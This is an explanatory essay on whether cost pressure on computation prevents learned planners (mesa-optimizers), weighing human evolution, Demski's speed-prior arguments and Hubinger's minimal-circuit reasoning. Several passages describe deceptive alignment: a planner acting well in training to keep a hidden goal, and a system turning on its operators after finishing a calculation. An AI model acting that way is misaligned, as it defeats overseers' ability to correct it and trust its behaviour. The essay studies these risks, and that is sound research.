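# Human planning as evidence on whether cost pressure prevents mesa-optimization

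## What mesa-optimization is and why cost pressure was expected to prevent it

Mesa-optimization occurs when a process that searches for good systems, such as the training of a neural network, finds a system that runs a search of its own. AI safety researchers took up the idea in the late 2010s because the inner search might serve a goal that nobody chose. Some of them hoped that penalizing computation during training would prevent this, because search takes a lot of computation. But natural selection worked against ancestors whose brains used more energy or took longer to decide for the same result, and it still produced humans, who plan. A compute penalty may therefore fail to keep planners out of trained networks.

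The base optimizer is the process that does the selecting, such as natural selection or gradient descent, which changes every weight of a network slightly in the direction that lowers its error. A mesa-optimizer is a system that a base optimizer produces and that itself searches for options that score well on an objective it represents internally. ("Mesa" comes from Greek and is used as the opposite of "meta" because the extra layer of optimization sits below the base optimizer.) The inner search at issue here is mostly planning, which means choosing an action by working out the consequences of several possible courses of action and comparing them. A heuristic is a rule that goes directly from situation to action without planning, and in people and animals it is often a habit.

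A chess player can arrive at the same move by planning or by using a heuristic. In a puzzle from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), White's only winning move is to give up a knight, which a pawn has to take, and White's rook then delivers mate. A player who finds the knight move by thinking through the capture and the mate, and through what would follow other moves, is planning. A player who has met the position before and plays the memorized reply is using a heuristic. Jenner and colleagues studied which of the two the network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero resembles, and found that it represents future moves within a single forward pass (one run from input to output). In positions where the network finds a single best line, a simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations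 with 92% accuracy.

### A definition that turns on internal structure

The term "mesa-optimization" and its standard definition come from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of outputs, plans, policies or the like for elements that score high on an objective function, and explicitly represents that function. Whether something is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, not on what it achieves. For example, a bottle cap reliably holds water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching and the cap itself runs no search.

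*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022), a forum post, illustrates the inner search with a short program. In it, the system proposes a candidate action, simulates what would happen, scores the outcome with its own objective, keeps the action if it beats the best so far, and repeats until it is time to stop. Each further candidate needs another simulation, while a heuristic needs none. Cost pressure, meaning any selection against systems that use more energy, time or computation for the same performance, therefore directly disfavors this loop.

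Mesa-optimization is defined by a model's internal structure, even though training mostly selects on behavior. Evan Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that behavior doesn't determine that structure. A model with an objective and a search procedure can give the same results throughout training as a model with a large bundle of heuristics, yet the two can behave differently in a situation that training did not cover. Predicting which one training will produce therefore requires asking what each looks like inside and whether the training process favors one kind of structure. A model's behavior can also hide what it has computed. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports positions where the Leela chess network works out the winning move by look-ahead, then plays a quieter one because its last layers favor safe moves.

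Hubinger and colleagues conceded in 2019 that nobody had a general and precise definition of an optimizer. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (Demski, 2021) calls "internal search" too vague for formal work and lists possible substitutes. One is any significant inference at the time of use, which researchers could rule out by limiting a network's layers or running time. With that substitute, a compute limit would prevent mesa-optimization almost by definition, but much computation that has nothing to do with goals would also count as mesa-optimization.

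### Why a learned planner worries safety researchers

Hubinger's usual illustration is a maze. A programmer trains a network on small mazes, rewarding it for reaching the end, which happens to be marked with a green arrow. Later the network is tested on larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. It may get lost, or it may go to the end as intended. It may also navigate the larger maze skillfully but stop at the arrow, because reaching the arrow and reaching the end earned the same reward in training and the network learned the wrong goal.

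The last outcome is the troubling one. In the 2019 vocabulary, the base objective (what training rewards) and the mesa-objective (what the learned planner pursues) agree on the training data and differ elsewhere, so the system remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues call the task of making the two objectives match inner alignment. They also describe a more extreme possibility, deceptive alignment, in which a planner recognizes that it is in training and goes to the end of the maze so that training leaves its goal intact and it can go to the arrow later. This strategy requires comparing possible futures, which a fixed rule from situation to action does not do.

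In 2019 nobody could point to a clear example of a mesa-optimizer. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) offer one, a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Its training reward includes a small penalty for each step, but its internal scoring of moves leaves that penalty out. The researchers regard this mismatch as benign.

Inner alignment looked hard, but Hubinger and colleagues noted that it might be avoidable. If base optimizers could be kept from producing mesa-optimizers, there would be no inner goal to align. This prompted interest in what makes them more or less likely to appear.

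### The delegation argument

Doing well at a task requires narrowing an enormous space of possible policies down to a few good ones. Hubinger and colleagues measure this narrowing in bits, one for each halving of the space, and observe that it can happen in two places. The base optimizer can do it during training and produce a set of finely tuned heuristics, or the trained system can do part of it by searching each time it acts. On this view, planning is optimization that the base optimizer has left to the trained system. Search is unnecessary in tic-tac-toe, since a few simple rules produce perfect play. Search helps in chess, where the best programs of the time relied on a hand-coded tree search guided by learned heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues also give a small model in which leaving optimization to the trained system becomes more advantageous as environments grow more diverse.

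A time penalty applies to the running system, not to the training process. The system is penalized for the time it spends on each search, but it can use a heuristic worked out in training almost instantly. The base optimizer should therefore do more of the work in advance and store the answers, which is called amortization.

Penalizing the time a system takes to run has a different effect from penalizing its description length, the number of bits needed to write it down. Suppose a system has to get through one long, complicated maze. It can store the full list of turns, which takes many bits but hardly any time to follow, or a general method for finding paths, which takes few bits but much longer to run. A penalty on description length favors the method, and so favors a planner, even if training only ever includes that one maze. A penalty on time favors the list. Hubinger and colleagues accordingly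 hypothesized that penalizing description length favors mesa-optimizers and that penalizing time disfavors them.

They then took this idea to its limit and conjectured that no minimal circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer, though they labeled this speculative. The circuits are boolean, meaning networks of simple logic gates. A minimal circuit has either the fewest gates, which stands in for total work, or the smallest depth (the length of the longest path from input to output), which stands in for time.

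The conjecture grew out of a question that Paul Christiano had posed a year earlier in *Open question* (Christiano, 2018). Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", the older word for an inner agent that does its job well only because doing so serves some other end. Christiano suspected that it could not, because a daemon has to use some of its gates to decide whether to predict well, and a smaller circuit could leave out that decision and just predict well. The natural way to prove this is to take any daemon and build a smaller circuit from it, but the agent's reasoning might be so thoroughly scrambled into the rest of the computation that no efficient procedure could cut it out. Christiano also doubted that the question mattered much in itself, because almost all realistic learning procedures have a strong bias toward simplicity.

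The 2019 conjecture is stronger than this intuition supports. Christiano's shortcut removes the reasoning about whether to do the job, but not obviously the search that the job itself requires. A chess circuit with no reasoning about whether to play well may still need to look several moves ahead. Demski similarly argues against the idea that the fastest solution to nearly everything is a lookup table. A table needs an entry for every combination of inputs, so thirty yes-or-no inputs already require about a billion entries. Wherever a cleverer method exists, the circuit that runs it will be smaller than the table. Textbook AI algorithms are largely clever methods for problems that look exponential, so small circuits should often contain sophisticated algorithms.

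Hubinger (2019) argued against the hope by another route in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, published within months of the 2019 paper. Hubinger imagines a set of tasks such as "classify this image, given this training data", varied enough that the fastest way to handle them all is to run a learning algorithm on each. The minimal circuit for the whole set then performs a search over models. But the fastest search need not find the fastest model, so any protection that speed gave the circuit does not extend to the model it finds. If that search finds a deceptive model on even one task, there is a task whose minimal circuit behaves deceptively.

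A commenter objected that the fastest program would have the good policies written in directly, with a set of conditions for choosing the right one. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function, where running gradient descent should be faster than looking up the answer in a vast table. The commenter agreed that a table would be slower, but still expected a combination of very good heuristics to be faster than any learning algorithm. The result depends on premises that nobody has established for real networks. Hubinger concluded that a time penalty cannot be the entire solution, though it may be one component.

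### The human case, and three claims about cost

Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 paper uses humans to illustrate mesa-optimization. To a first approximation, they write, evolution selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness. Plants and most other organisms only carry out heuristics that evolution has already selected, but human brains also run goal-directed searches, so people can do things that are new from evolution's standpoint, such as build computers. People also mostly do not care how common their genes become, and some decide to have no children. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, still gives humans as the famous example. But Hubinger and colleagues did not expect the comparison to survive intense scrutiny, and offered it only as an "evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)". The passage is about human goals differing from what evolution selects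 for, and makes no claim about the resources that thinking uses.

People debating compute penalties conflate three claims: that cost pressure makes planners impossible, that it makes them less likely, and that it changes what kind of planner appears. An existence proof can settle some of these claims but is useless for others.

A single example can refute only the claim that planners cannot arise under cost pressure. If brains evolved under pressure to save energy and time, and if humans plan in the sense defined above, then that claim is false. Demski makes a version of this point about running time, arguing that penalties of the usual form leave room for humanlike intelligence. Humans count against the looser, more practical hope that a moderate penalty, of the sort an engineer might add to training, would be enough to prevent planners. They are not a counterexample to the minimal-circuit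 conjecture, because nobody thinks the human brain is the smallest circuit that could do what it does.

Hubinger and colleagues hypothesized only that time penalties make planners less likely, and one species of planner cannot refute that. A penalty that cut the chance of a planner from nine in ten to one in ten would still produce one occasionally. Testing the hypothesis requires comparing how often planning arises under heavy and light cost pressure in similar environments. Plants do not help much, since they might lack planning either because it uses too many resources or because they would have little use for it.

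The remaining claim is that cost pressure shapes the planner. Hubinger and colleagues warn in the 2019 paper that a time penalty is a "double-edged sword". If evolution had made humans care directly about spreading their genes, each person would have had to work out that eating, cooperating and avoiding injury serve that end. A child would have to realize that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Caring directly about food, company and pain takes far less computation. Similarly, a penalty on computation may reduce the number of planners but push those that remain toward easier substitute goals, which match the base objective in training but may not match it afterward. Cost pressure can also alter the search itself, since a working planner would probably use many heuristics to speed it up. Humans fit this picture, but we can't tell from one species how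 much of it is due to cost pressure. Demski weighed the arguments in 2021 and saw no strong basis yet for thinking that a runtime penalty improves matters. Demski also reported that some people expected it to make matters worse, because a system short of time has an extra reason to run complex, value-driven computations to decide what is worth thinking about.

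## The argument that human planning shows cost pressure is not enough

Abram Demski gave the argument from humans its most exact form in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021). Demski considers whether several scoring rules that favor short or fast programs could keep out mesa-optimizers. One rule has an adjustable penalty on running time, which could be raised to try to leave programs no time to plan. Demski argues that something like a human mind would survive at any setting, because people use a roughly fixed amount of processing for each thing they say or do.

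Demski argues that anyone who wants to rely on a penalty needs an argument that planners will not appear, or will appear extremely rarely. Finding a flaw in one account of how they might appear isn't enough. Demski's own concern is that a rich space of programs contains some mesa-optimizers, some of which score well, and a powerful search narrows that space to the few programs with the highest scores, so there is some chance that the search returns a mesa-optimizer. Human evolution only illustrates this argument. Demski complains of one person who took the comparison with evolution so literally that they expected no trouble from networks trained only to predict text, on the grounds that nothing rewards those networks for being goal-directed.

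Richard Ngo objected in the comments that the worry still needs a positive case, because otherwise there is no reason to spend effort ruling out this possibility rather than another. Demski conceded the point and offered a broad case: mesa-optimizers are in the search space and would score well in training, so we should expect to see them. Humans support this part of the argument, since they are planners that exist and do well at an enormous range of tasks. It remains open whether a time penalty would lower a humanlike planner's score enough for other programs to beat it.

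### Putting a price on running time

Demski starts from the speed prior, a bias in selection that favors programs which run in fewer steps. It modifies Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every program consistent with the data and gives each one half the weight of a program one bit shorter. Under the speed prior, taking twice as long counts against a program as much as being one bit longer. The resulting score is called Levin complexity, and lower is better:

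l + log₂ t

Here l is the description length in bits and t is the running time in steps. A 1,000-bit program that runs for about a million steps (2²⁰) scores 1,020. If it runs for about a billion steps (2³⁰), it scores 1,030, so a thousand times more computation raises the score only as much as ten extra bits of code.

A program that has to produce n particular bits of output can store them, which adds n bits to its length, or compute them in t steps, which adds log₂ t to its penalty. Ignoring the length of the code that computes them, computing adds less than storing as long as t is less than 2ⁿ. For 100 bits the limit is about 10³⁰ steps, which would take a supercomputer running at 10¹⁸ steps a second about 40,000 years. A penalty this mild excludes almost nothing that anyone could build. Demski notes that minimal circuits have a similar limit, since they too exclude only computations that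 grow faster than exponentially.

To get a stricter limit, Demski replaces the logarithm with any increasing function f:

l + f(t)

Computing n bits now carries a smaller penalty than storing them as long as f(t) is less than n. A program can therefore usefully run for at most f⁻¹(n) steps, where f⁻¹ is the inverse of f. Demski calls this limit the computational ceiling. If f(t) = √t, the ceiling is n², so a program producing 1,000 bits can run for up to a million steps before storing them carries the smaller penalty. Someone who believes that dangerous computations take time proportional to n³ or more could use this version. At n = 1,000, a computation of n³ steps takes a billion steps and has a penalty of about 31,600 bits, compared with 1,000 bits for storing the answer.

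### Why people fit under the ceiling

A brain can do only so much processing before each word or movement. If the maximum is B steps, then n outputs take at most B × n steps, so the total grows at most in proportion to the length of the output. In this sense, Demski says, humans are linear-time algorithms. But every program needs at least one step to produce each piece of output, so no program's running time can grow more slowly than linearly with the length of its output. A limit strict enough to exclude all linear-time programs would therefore exclude every program that produces long outputs, including heuristics.

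Here is an example with the square-root penalty and invented numbers. Suppose a thinker's code is a million bits long and it spends a million steps on each bit of output. The penalty favors storing the output only up to about 2.6 million bits, where the two scores are equal. Beyond that, the thinker has the lower, and therefore better, score. At 100 million bits, it scores 11 million and storage scores 100 million.

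Adam Shimi objected in the comments that a brain of fixed size, with a maximum amount of processing per output, is a constant-time algorithm. Describing how running time grows requires a problem that can get bigger. Theorists who study chess this way define the game for boards of any size, but nobody has a comparable way to scale up what human brains do. Demski replied that the relevant size is the amount of data a person has taken in. People react about equally fast however long they have lived, but how they react depends on memory, which depends on their whole history. To reproduce someone's response after X pieces of data, a program has to process all X of them, so its running time grows in proportion to X. A system that had no memory, or that looked only at a fixed window of recent data, would be constant-time.

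Shimi accepted this way of measuring but wondered whether a longer history might make memory harder to use, so that the time would grow with the square of X. Demski had assumed a brain of fixed size with an upper limit on memory. Demski also granted that someone might decode the brain and find an algorithm that is quadratic in, say, the size of working memory. Researchers would then know what it takes to scale up human intelligence, but existing human intelligence would still run in linear time. Shimi then agreed that this was a strong argument that complexity penalties do not rule out mesa-optimizers.

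The earlier agreement with Demski's claim that penalties of this form can't rule out humanlike intelligence went slightly too far. The claim holds only for penalties that grow more slowly than time, such as √t, under which a humanlike planner always beats storage once the job is long enough. If the penalty grows in proportion to time, the outcome depends on how many steps the planner needs per bit of output. Let f(t) = t/1,000, so that every thousand steps add the same penalty as one bit of description. This penalty still allows outputs of any length, but the thinker from the earlier example now incurs 1,000 bits for each bit of output, which it could have stored for one, and a longer output doesn't help. A program that takes 500 steps per bit incurs only half a bit and beats storage.

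But such a penalty would also exclude any perception or language processing that needs more than about a thousand steps per bit, whether or not that processing compares plans. Shimi made a related point in the same exchange, that even if there were a threshold below which mesa-optimization does not appear, it might be too low for a system to be competitive. This was Shimi's main reason for doubting complexity penalties, and Demski agreed. The human example is better used to argue that, although a penalty can be harsh enough to exclude people, nobody has shown that a system under such a penalty could still do the work that makes AI worth building.

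The comparison with storage also makes penalties look more effective against planning than they would be on most real tasks, because it treats the output as one fixed string. A system that relies on storage and has to respond to its surroundings would need a full lookup table, which takes about a million bits for twenty yes-or-no inputs and one-bit answers. Even with the harsh penalty above, a planner that adds 1,000 bits per answer would have a lower total penalty than the table until it had answered about a thousand questions, ignoring the length of the planner's own code. Good heuristics can avoid storing the full table, but then the planner has to be compared with the heuristics, and a rule about growth rates can't settle that comparison.

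A limit on computation per output also doesn't limit total computation. Demski imagines a system that will turn against its operators once it has finished a specific calculation, such as recovering a password from its cryptographic hash (a scrambled version that is hard to reverse). A lower limit slows the calculation, but an AI that controls traffic has to run for years and can spread the work over that time. Similarly, a person who can give a decision only a few minutes a day can still think it through over a month, as long as they remember where they left off.

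This reasoning doesn't use the history of the human brain. Demski treats a person as an example of a program with a known limit on its processing, and the argument would be the same if energy had been unlimited throughout human evolution. Someone who thinks natural selection works nothing like gradient descent can therefore still accept it. But by itself, the argument only shows that humanlike planners can run within a certain processing limit. Whether a search under cost pressure would select one depends on how much planning improves performance and how many resources the alternatives need.

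### When planning is worth its cost

Hubinger and colleagues proposed a small model of this choice in 2019. It omits the computation needed to run a planner, but a term for it is easy to add.

Their model concerns an environment made up of N different instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. The base optimizer has P bits of optimization power to spend, a quantity roughly proportional to the number of training steps. It can spend some of them on producing a system that searches for itself. Let x be the number of bits of optimization that the trained system applies each time it meets an instance, and let f(x) be the number of bits that the base optimizer has to spend to get a system capable of this. (This f is unrelated to Demski's time penalty.) The base optimizer spends the remaining P − f(x) bits on tuning heuristics, and it has to spread them over all N instances. The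 trained system can point its whole search at whichever instance it is facing. The total optimization per instance is therefore (P − f(x))/N + x, and the base optimizer picks the x that makes this largest:

x* = argmax [(P − f(x))/N + x]

The base optimizer can't use more optimization power than it has, so P − f(x) must be at least zero. x also has a maximum, because the trained system has limited computing power.

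Suppose the base optimizer has P = 1,000,000 bits of optimization and uses 1,000 of them for each bit of search ability, so f(x) = 1,000x. In an environment with 5,000 instances, a system that relies only on heuristics gets 200 bits of tuning per instance. If the base optimizer uses 10,000 bits to produce a system that searches with 10 bits, tuning falls to 198 bits per instance, but the search brings the total to 208. With only 500 instances, heuristics alone get 2,000 bits per instance, while the planner reaches only 1,990. In general, when f(x) = ax, planning is better if the number of instances, N, is greater than a. Hubinger and colleagues explain the simplicity of plant behavior in the same way, arguing that evolution had to spread its work on plants over many circumstances.

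A running cost changes this rule. The extension that follows is an illustration and does not come from the 2019 paper. Let every bit of search cost λ in energy or time, measured in the same units as the benefit of a bit of optimization. The quantity to maximize becomes

(P − ax)/N + x − λx

which can be rearranged as P/N + x(1 − λ − a/N). Searching more helps only if the bracket is positive, so planning pays when N > a/(1 − λ). With a = 1,000 the thresholds are:

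| Running cost per bit of search (λ) | Instances needed before planning pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 10,000 |
| 0.99 | 100,000 |
| 1 or more | planning never pays |

In the environment with 5,000 instances, the planner's 208 bits fall to 203 when λ is 0.5, still above the heuristics' 200. The planner ties with the heuristics at λ = 0.8 and falls to 199 bits at λ = 0.9. The assumption that f(x) = ax matters little. For any fixed amount of search x, and any f with f(0) = 0, the planner beats pure heuristics when N > f(x)/(x(1 − λ)). A running cost therefore always multiplies the required diversity by 1/(1 − λ). In this model, cost pressure raises the threshold, and it excludes planners from every environment only when the running cost of a bit of search is at least one bit.

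If the model describes human evolution, then N(1 − λ) was greater than a for our ancestors. But we can't estimate N, λ or a separately from the fact that humans plan. The running cost could have been heavy and the environment extremely varied, or both could have been moderate. An engineer who adds a compute penalty to training raises λ for a different system, with its own N and a. So the human case shows that a positive λ need not be enough to prevent planning, but not whether λ = 0.5 would be enough for a particular network. We would need evidence to find out how varied the environments that reward planning are.

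The engineer can also reduce N. Hubinger and colleagues suggest highly restricting the tasks of AI systems, for example by building many narrow services in place of one general system, which leaves less variety for search to exploit. In the model, a modest running cost and a narrow task can together rule out a planner that neither would rule out alone. With a = 1,000, a planner has the advantage at N = 1,500 with no running cost, and at N = 3,000 with λ = 0.5, but not at N = 1,500 with λ = 0.5.

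Hubinger and colleagues describe their model as a toy with many questionable assumptions, at least three of which bear on cost pressure. One is that every instance needs a completely distinct policy. Real instances overlap, and a heuristic tuned for one often helps with others. Hubinger and colleagues similarly acknowledge that N, the number of instances, is vague because environments can vary at different levels. One environment might always have the same broad features with random details, while another might have two broad types.

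The model also sets no limit on how much optimization an instance can use. Suppose no instance can use more than 150 bits. In the example environment with 5,000 instances, the base optimizer can already supply 200 bits per instance, so planning adds nothing, and even a tiny penalty for running it favors heuristics. Planning becomes useful only once N passes about 6,700, where a budget of a million bits can no longer provide 150 for each instance. A large training budget can therefore make a small penalty effective. Hubinger and colleagues observed that developers of many systems at the time used vastly more computation to train them than to run them, and that this seemed to favor heuristics.

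Assuming a constant cost per bit understates the cost of search. Each bit of optimization halves the set of remaining options, so a system that searches blindly has to examine about 2ˣ candidates to achieve x bits, and every further bit doubles the work. Suppose each candidate costs c, with N = 10,000 and a = 1,000 as before. The best amount of search is about 10 bits when c is 0.001, 7 bits when c is 0.01, and a little under 4 bits when c is 0.1. It reaches zero when c is about 1.3. Search guided by good heuristics examines fewer candidates, so its cost falls between this and the constant-cost version. Under the steeper cost, a heavier penalty shrinks the search gradually and again removes it only when even the first few candidates cost more than they gain.

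### When the cheapest solution is itself a learner

Neither argument so far covers a penalty strong enough to select the system that does the job with the fewest resources. Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* addresses this case, using a short formal construction to support the idea that such a system may itself be a learner.

Hubinger models each task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, rules for how each action changes the state, and a reward for each step. He considers the smallest circuit whose average reward across a set of such tasks reaches some threshold B. He assumes that this circuit works by searching for a good policy for the task at hand and then running that policy, and that on at least one task, T_bad, the policy it finds behaves deceptively.

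The remaining step merges all the tasks into one. The merged task starts by drawing one of the original tasks with equal probability, then a starting state within that task. Its average reward equals the average reward across the original set, so the smallest circuit that reaches B is the same as before. That circuit is now the minimal circuit for a single task, and it behaves deceptively whenever T_bad is drawn. Hubinger describes the circuit as doing its best to find a policy that solves the problem, though nothing pushes it to find a minimal policy.

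A commenter pointed out that the proof treats deception only as a property a circuit can have on some input, and never uses the assumption that the circuit searches. The same steps show that if the minimal circuit for a set of tasks has any such property on one of them, then so does the minimal circuit for some single task. Hubinger agreed, and said the details about search are meant to make the assumptions believable. The conclusion therefore depends on the assumptions that the minimal circuit for some natural set of tasks is a learner, and that this learner sometimes finds something deceptive.

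The main objection is to the assumption about learning. It holds that the fastest program would have good policies written in and would just pick the right one. The objector added that in a fully predictable environment the program needs to store only the single best sequence of actions. Part of Hubinger's reply is that a table of stored answers probably is faster at first, but it grows with every new problem, while a learner takes about the same time on each, so the learner becomes faster at some finite number of problems. If, for example, a learner takes ten million gates and each stored answer takes a thousand, the learner is faster once there are more than 10,000 problems. This has the same form as the threshold in the 2019 model, where a planner wins once the environment contains enough distinct instances to make up for the effort of producing it.

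Hubinger and the objector also disagreed about what the penalty applies to. In a circuit, every stored answer takes up gates, even if it is never used. A program can leave most of its stored answers unread, and it can find one entry in a sorted list of a million with about twenty comparisons. A lookup table therefore does badly under a penalty on size but can do very well under a penalty on steps. The objector first tried to show that the two measures are equivalent by imagining a machine that works through a circuit one gate at a time, but then withdrew the argument. Hubinger's reply is thus stronger for minimal circuits than for fastest programs. Neural networks mostly resemble circuits in this respect, since in most architectures one forward pass uses every weight, but a network that activates only some of its parts for each input is closer to a program.

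Vanessa Kosoy proposed another counterexample. Suppose the task is to predict the moves of an opponent who plans. A circuit that predicts them well has to contain something like the opponent's own reasoning, and no penalty will remove it without making the predictions worse. If the opponent also knows that the later games will differ from the training games, it can choose its training moves so that the best reply to them is one it can punish afterward, and the circuit does well in training but then loses. Hubinger and colleagues raise a milder version of this concern about people. Much training data consists of things that humans wrote or did, and predicting human behavior accurately may require something like human judgment. A system that can reason about someone else's planning could use the same machinery to plan for itself.

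One commenter on Christiano's *Open question* argued that a much better-designed mind might be far smaller than a human one and still be a daemon, and that very little of the brain's size is due to its particular goals. If the smallest system that leaves many descendants pursues other things, such as food and company, then minimal circuits are not daemon-free. But the commenter saw no good reason to expect this. Evolution may have given humans indirect goals because its search was limited, and a system that aimed directly at having descendants might do just as well with the same resources.

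Christiano later called Hubinger's argument a reasonably convincing negative answer to the original question, but he did not give up on penalties. He considered a case where some method of penalizing computation made an outer search safe without making it worse at its job. If the people evaluating the system understood why that method was safer, they would trust predictions from a safe inner search over those from an unsafe one, and training would push the system to use the safe method for its own searches too. Christiano thought it entirely unclear whether a speed penalty could be applied repeatedly in this way, but plausible enough that the counterexample should not deter researchers.

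## The argument that evolution is a poor guide to gradient descent

Natural selection can change a brain only by changing the genes that build it, while gradient descent changes a network's computation directly by adjusting its weights. Critics of using humans as evidence about neural networks base most of their argument on this difference. They say humans plan partly because evolution could not give them a lifetime's worth of good heuristics at birth. They think a training process that can build in those heuristics is less likely to produce a planner, so cost pressure might prevent planning in a neural network even though it failed to do so in our ancestors.

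In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use human evolution to argue that the goals of advanced AI will be unpredictable. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize this argument in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They point out that the genome holds very little information compared with the brain, and none of what an animal learns during its life, so selection can shape particular behaviors only coarsely. They liken evolution to training an algorithm that in turn trains a network. Their criticism is about the goals AI systems will have, but this difference between evolution and gradient descent also bears on whether those systems will plan.

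Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, introduced the term "genomic bottleneck" for this mismatch: a genome is far too small to specify a large brain's connections one by one, so it has to specify rules for growing them. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimate that the human genome holds about 10⁹ bits, while a list of the connections in the human cortex would take at least 10¹⁵, about a million times more. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, a full wiring diagram of the 302 neurons takes about 90,000 bits, or a few times that with connection strengths, and the genome holds about 200 million. The worm's genome could therefore in principle encode its reflexes connection by connection. The critics' argument thus applies to animals with large brains, which provide most of the examples of planning.

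### Storing answers in weights and in genes

A small example with invented numbers shows how access to the weights lets a base optimizer do the planning in advance. An animal or a network faces 1,000 different forks in a path. One branch of each fork leads to food, and an animal or network that has not seen the fork before can identify that branch only by working out where both go.

A simple network could have one weight, w, for each fork and turn right with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), so that a weight of zero gives a 50% chance. If right is the correct turn at some fork, gradient descent computes how fast the chance of reaching the food rises with w, which is p(1 − p), and increases w by that amount times a learning rate, here 4. Over three visits, the chance of turning right rises from 50% to 73%, then 86%, then 91%, while the other 999 weights don't change. After 3,000 visits, three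 to each fork, the network chooses correctly about 91% of the time, and further training brings it close to 100%. It uses a single weight for each choice because the two branches were already compared during training, through the rewards they produced. This is about the simplest form of amortization.

A genome with room for 20 instructions could store the correct turns for 20 of the 1,000 forks. The animal would guess at the other 980 and turn correctly 51% of the time. If the same 20 instructions could instead build a brain that traces both branches at each fork and takes the better one, the animal would always turn correctly. If a correct turn is worth 1 and thinking at each fork subtracts c, this animal does better than the one with stored answers whenever c is below 0.49. In the network, a planner does worse than stored answers as soon as c exceeds the small error that training has left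 in them. The environment and c are the same in both cases, and only the number of settings that the base optimizer can adjust differs.

As in the 2019 model with a limit on useful optimization, a large enough training budget lets even a tiny penalty on computation at run time tip the balance against planning. But the example assumes that all 1,000 forks appear in training. If a fraction q of the forks are new, stored answers are right only half the time on those and average 1 − q/2 overall, so a planner does better when c, the penalty for planning at each fork, is less than q/2. If a fifth of the forks are new, for example, the planner does better when c is below 0.1. And if new forks keep appearing during training, gradient descent will favor the planner just as natural selection did. Gradient descent's access to the weights matters most when training covers the situations the system later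 meets.

Evolution also stores answers where it can. Zador argues that most animal behavior comes from the genome rather than clever learning. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. Spiders are born ready to hunt. In each case, the same answer works for every generation. Zador notes that a fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but each individual has to learn where the local groves are. In the example's terms, evolution uses its 20 instructions on the forks that never change and leaves the rest to learning or planning.

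### Where selection and gradient descent coincide

A defender of the human case can answer that evolution and gradient descent are more alike than they seem. Under certain conditions, selection moves a genome, on average, in the same direction as gradient descent would.

In a simple model, a genome is one number, and fitness rises by 3 for each unit increase in it. A parent has two offspring, one with the number raised by 0.01 and one with it lowered by 0.01, so their fitness differs by 0.06. Selection is noisy and keeps the fitter offspring about 51.5% of the time, so the number rises by an average of 0.01 × (0.515 − 0.485) = 0.0003 per generation. If fitness rose by 6 per unit instead, selection would keep the fitter offspring about 53% of the time, and the average rise would be 0.0006. The average step is proportional to the slope of fitness, as in gradient descent, though here the movement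 is uphill, toward higher fitness. With many genes, the average step points in the direction in which fitness rises fastest.

The mathematical equivalence between evolution and gradient descent requires fitness to depend on the genome in a fixed way, whereas in nature it also depends on what rivals do. Genes must vary continuously, and mutations must be tiny and equally likely in every direction. The simplest version also assumes a single lineage that does not mix its genes with others, although the result still holds with mixing if every mutation eventually either spreads through the whole population or dies out. Real natural selection does not fully satisfy any of these conditions. Even where they hold, the noise is different, because gradient descent normally estimates the slope from a small batch of data. Two weights that matter for the same examples therefore tend to move together, while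 random mutations change them independently.

Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, takes the correspondence further for populations that reproduce asexually. Standard gradient descent and several refinements of it become faithful simulations of evolution once they include a specific kind of random drift. Adam, a common optimizer for neural networks, also needs a small change to its momentum term. Grimmer points out that biologists had equations of this type long before machine learning. In Lande's equation from the 1970s, Δz̄ = G∇ln W̄, a population's average traits move in the direction that raises the logarithm of mean fitness, scaled by the available genetic variation G. Frank (2025) fits natural selection, gradient descent and Adam into one law, Δθ = Mf + b + ξ. The parameters change by a force f toward better performance, rescaled by M, plus a bias b (momentum, for instance) and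 noise ξ. Grimmer objects that this law breaks algorithms into parts without showing whether a given algorithm could be an evolutionary process.

The critics can accept all of this, because the mathematics describes how adjustable quantities change and their objection is about which quantities are adjustable. The worm's genome is large enough to hold its whole wiring diagram, so selecting genomes might be nearly the same as adjusting the wiring directly. In humans, selection follows a gradient in a space of about 10⁹ bits, and a theorem about following gradients does not show what selection would have produced with 10¹⁵.

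### Search on a fixed budget

Hubinger and colleagues had suggested that training favors compressed policies and that search is a good way to compress one. Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, replies that they consider only a program's length and ignore the computation needed to run it. The extreme case is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. It is probably about the shortest sorting program possible, but on a long list it would effectively never finish. Human programmers accept some waste of this kind because their time is worth more than the computer's.

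A neural network has a fixed amount of computation for each forward pass. Vendrov describes training as looking for the parameters that give the best approximate answer with, say, 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiply-adds per step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Any search has to fit within those limits. Suppose, to use an invented number, that evaluating one candidate action takes a million multiply-adds per step. The network could evaluate 100 candidates in parallel, or use all 100 million for one much richer computation that goes straight from situation to action. Search is better only if choosing among 100 roughly evaluated candidates gives better results than the single richer computation. This trade-off exists even if no engineer adds a penalty for computation, because search uses computation that a better heuristic could have used.

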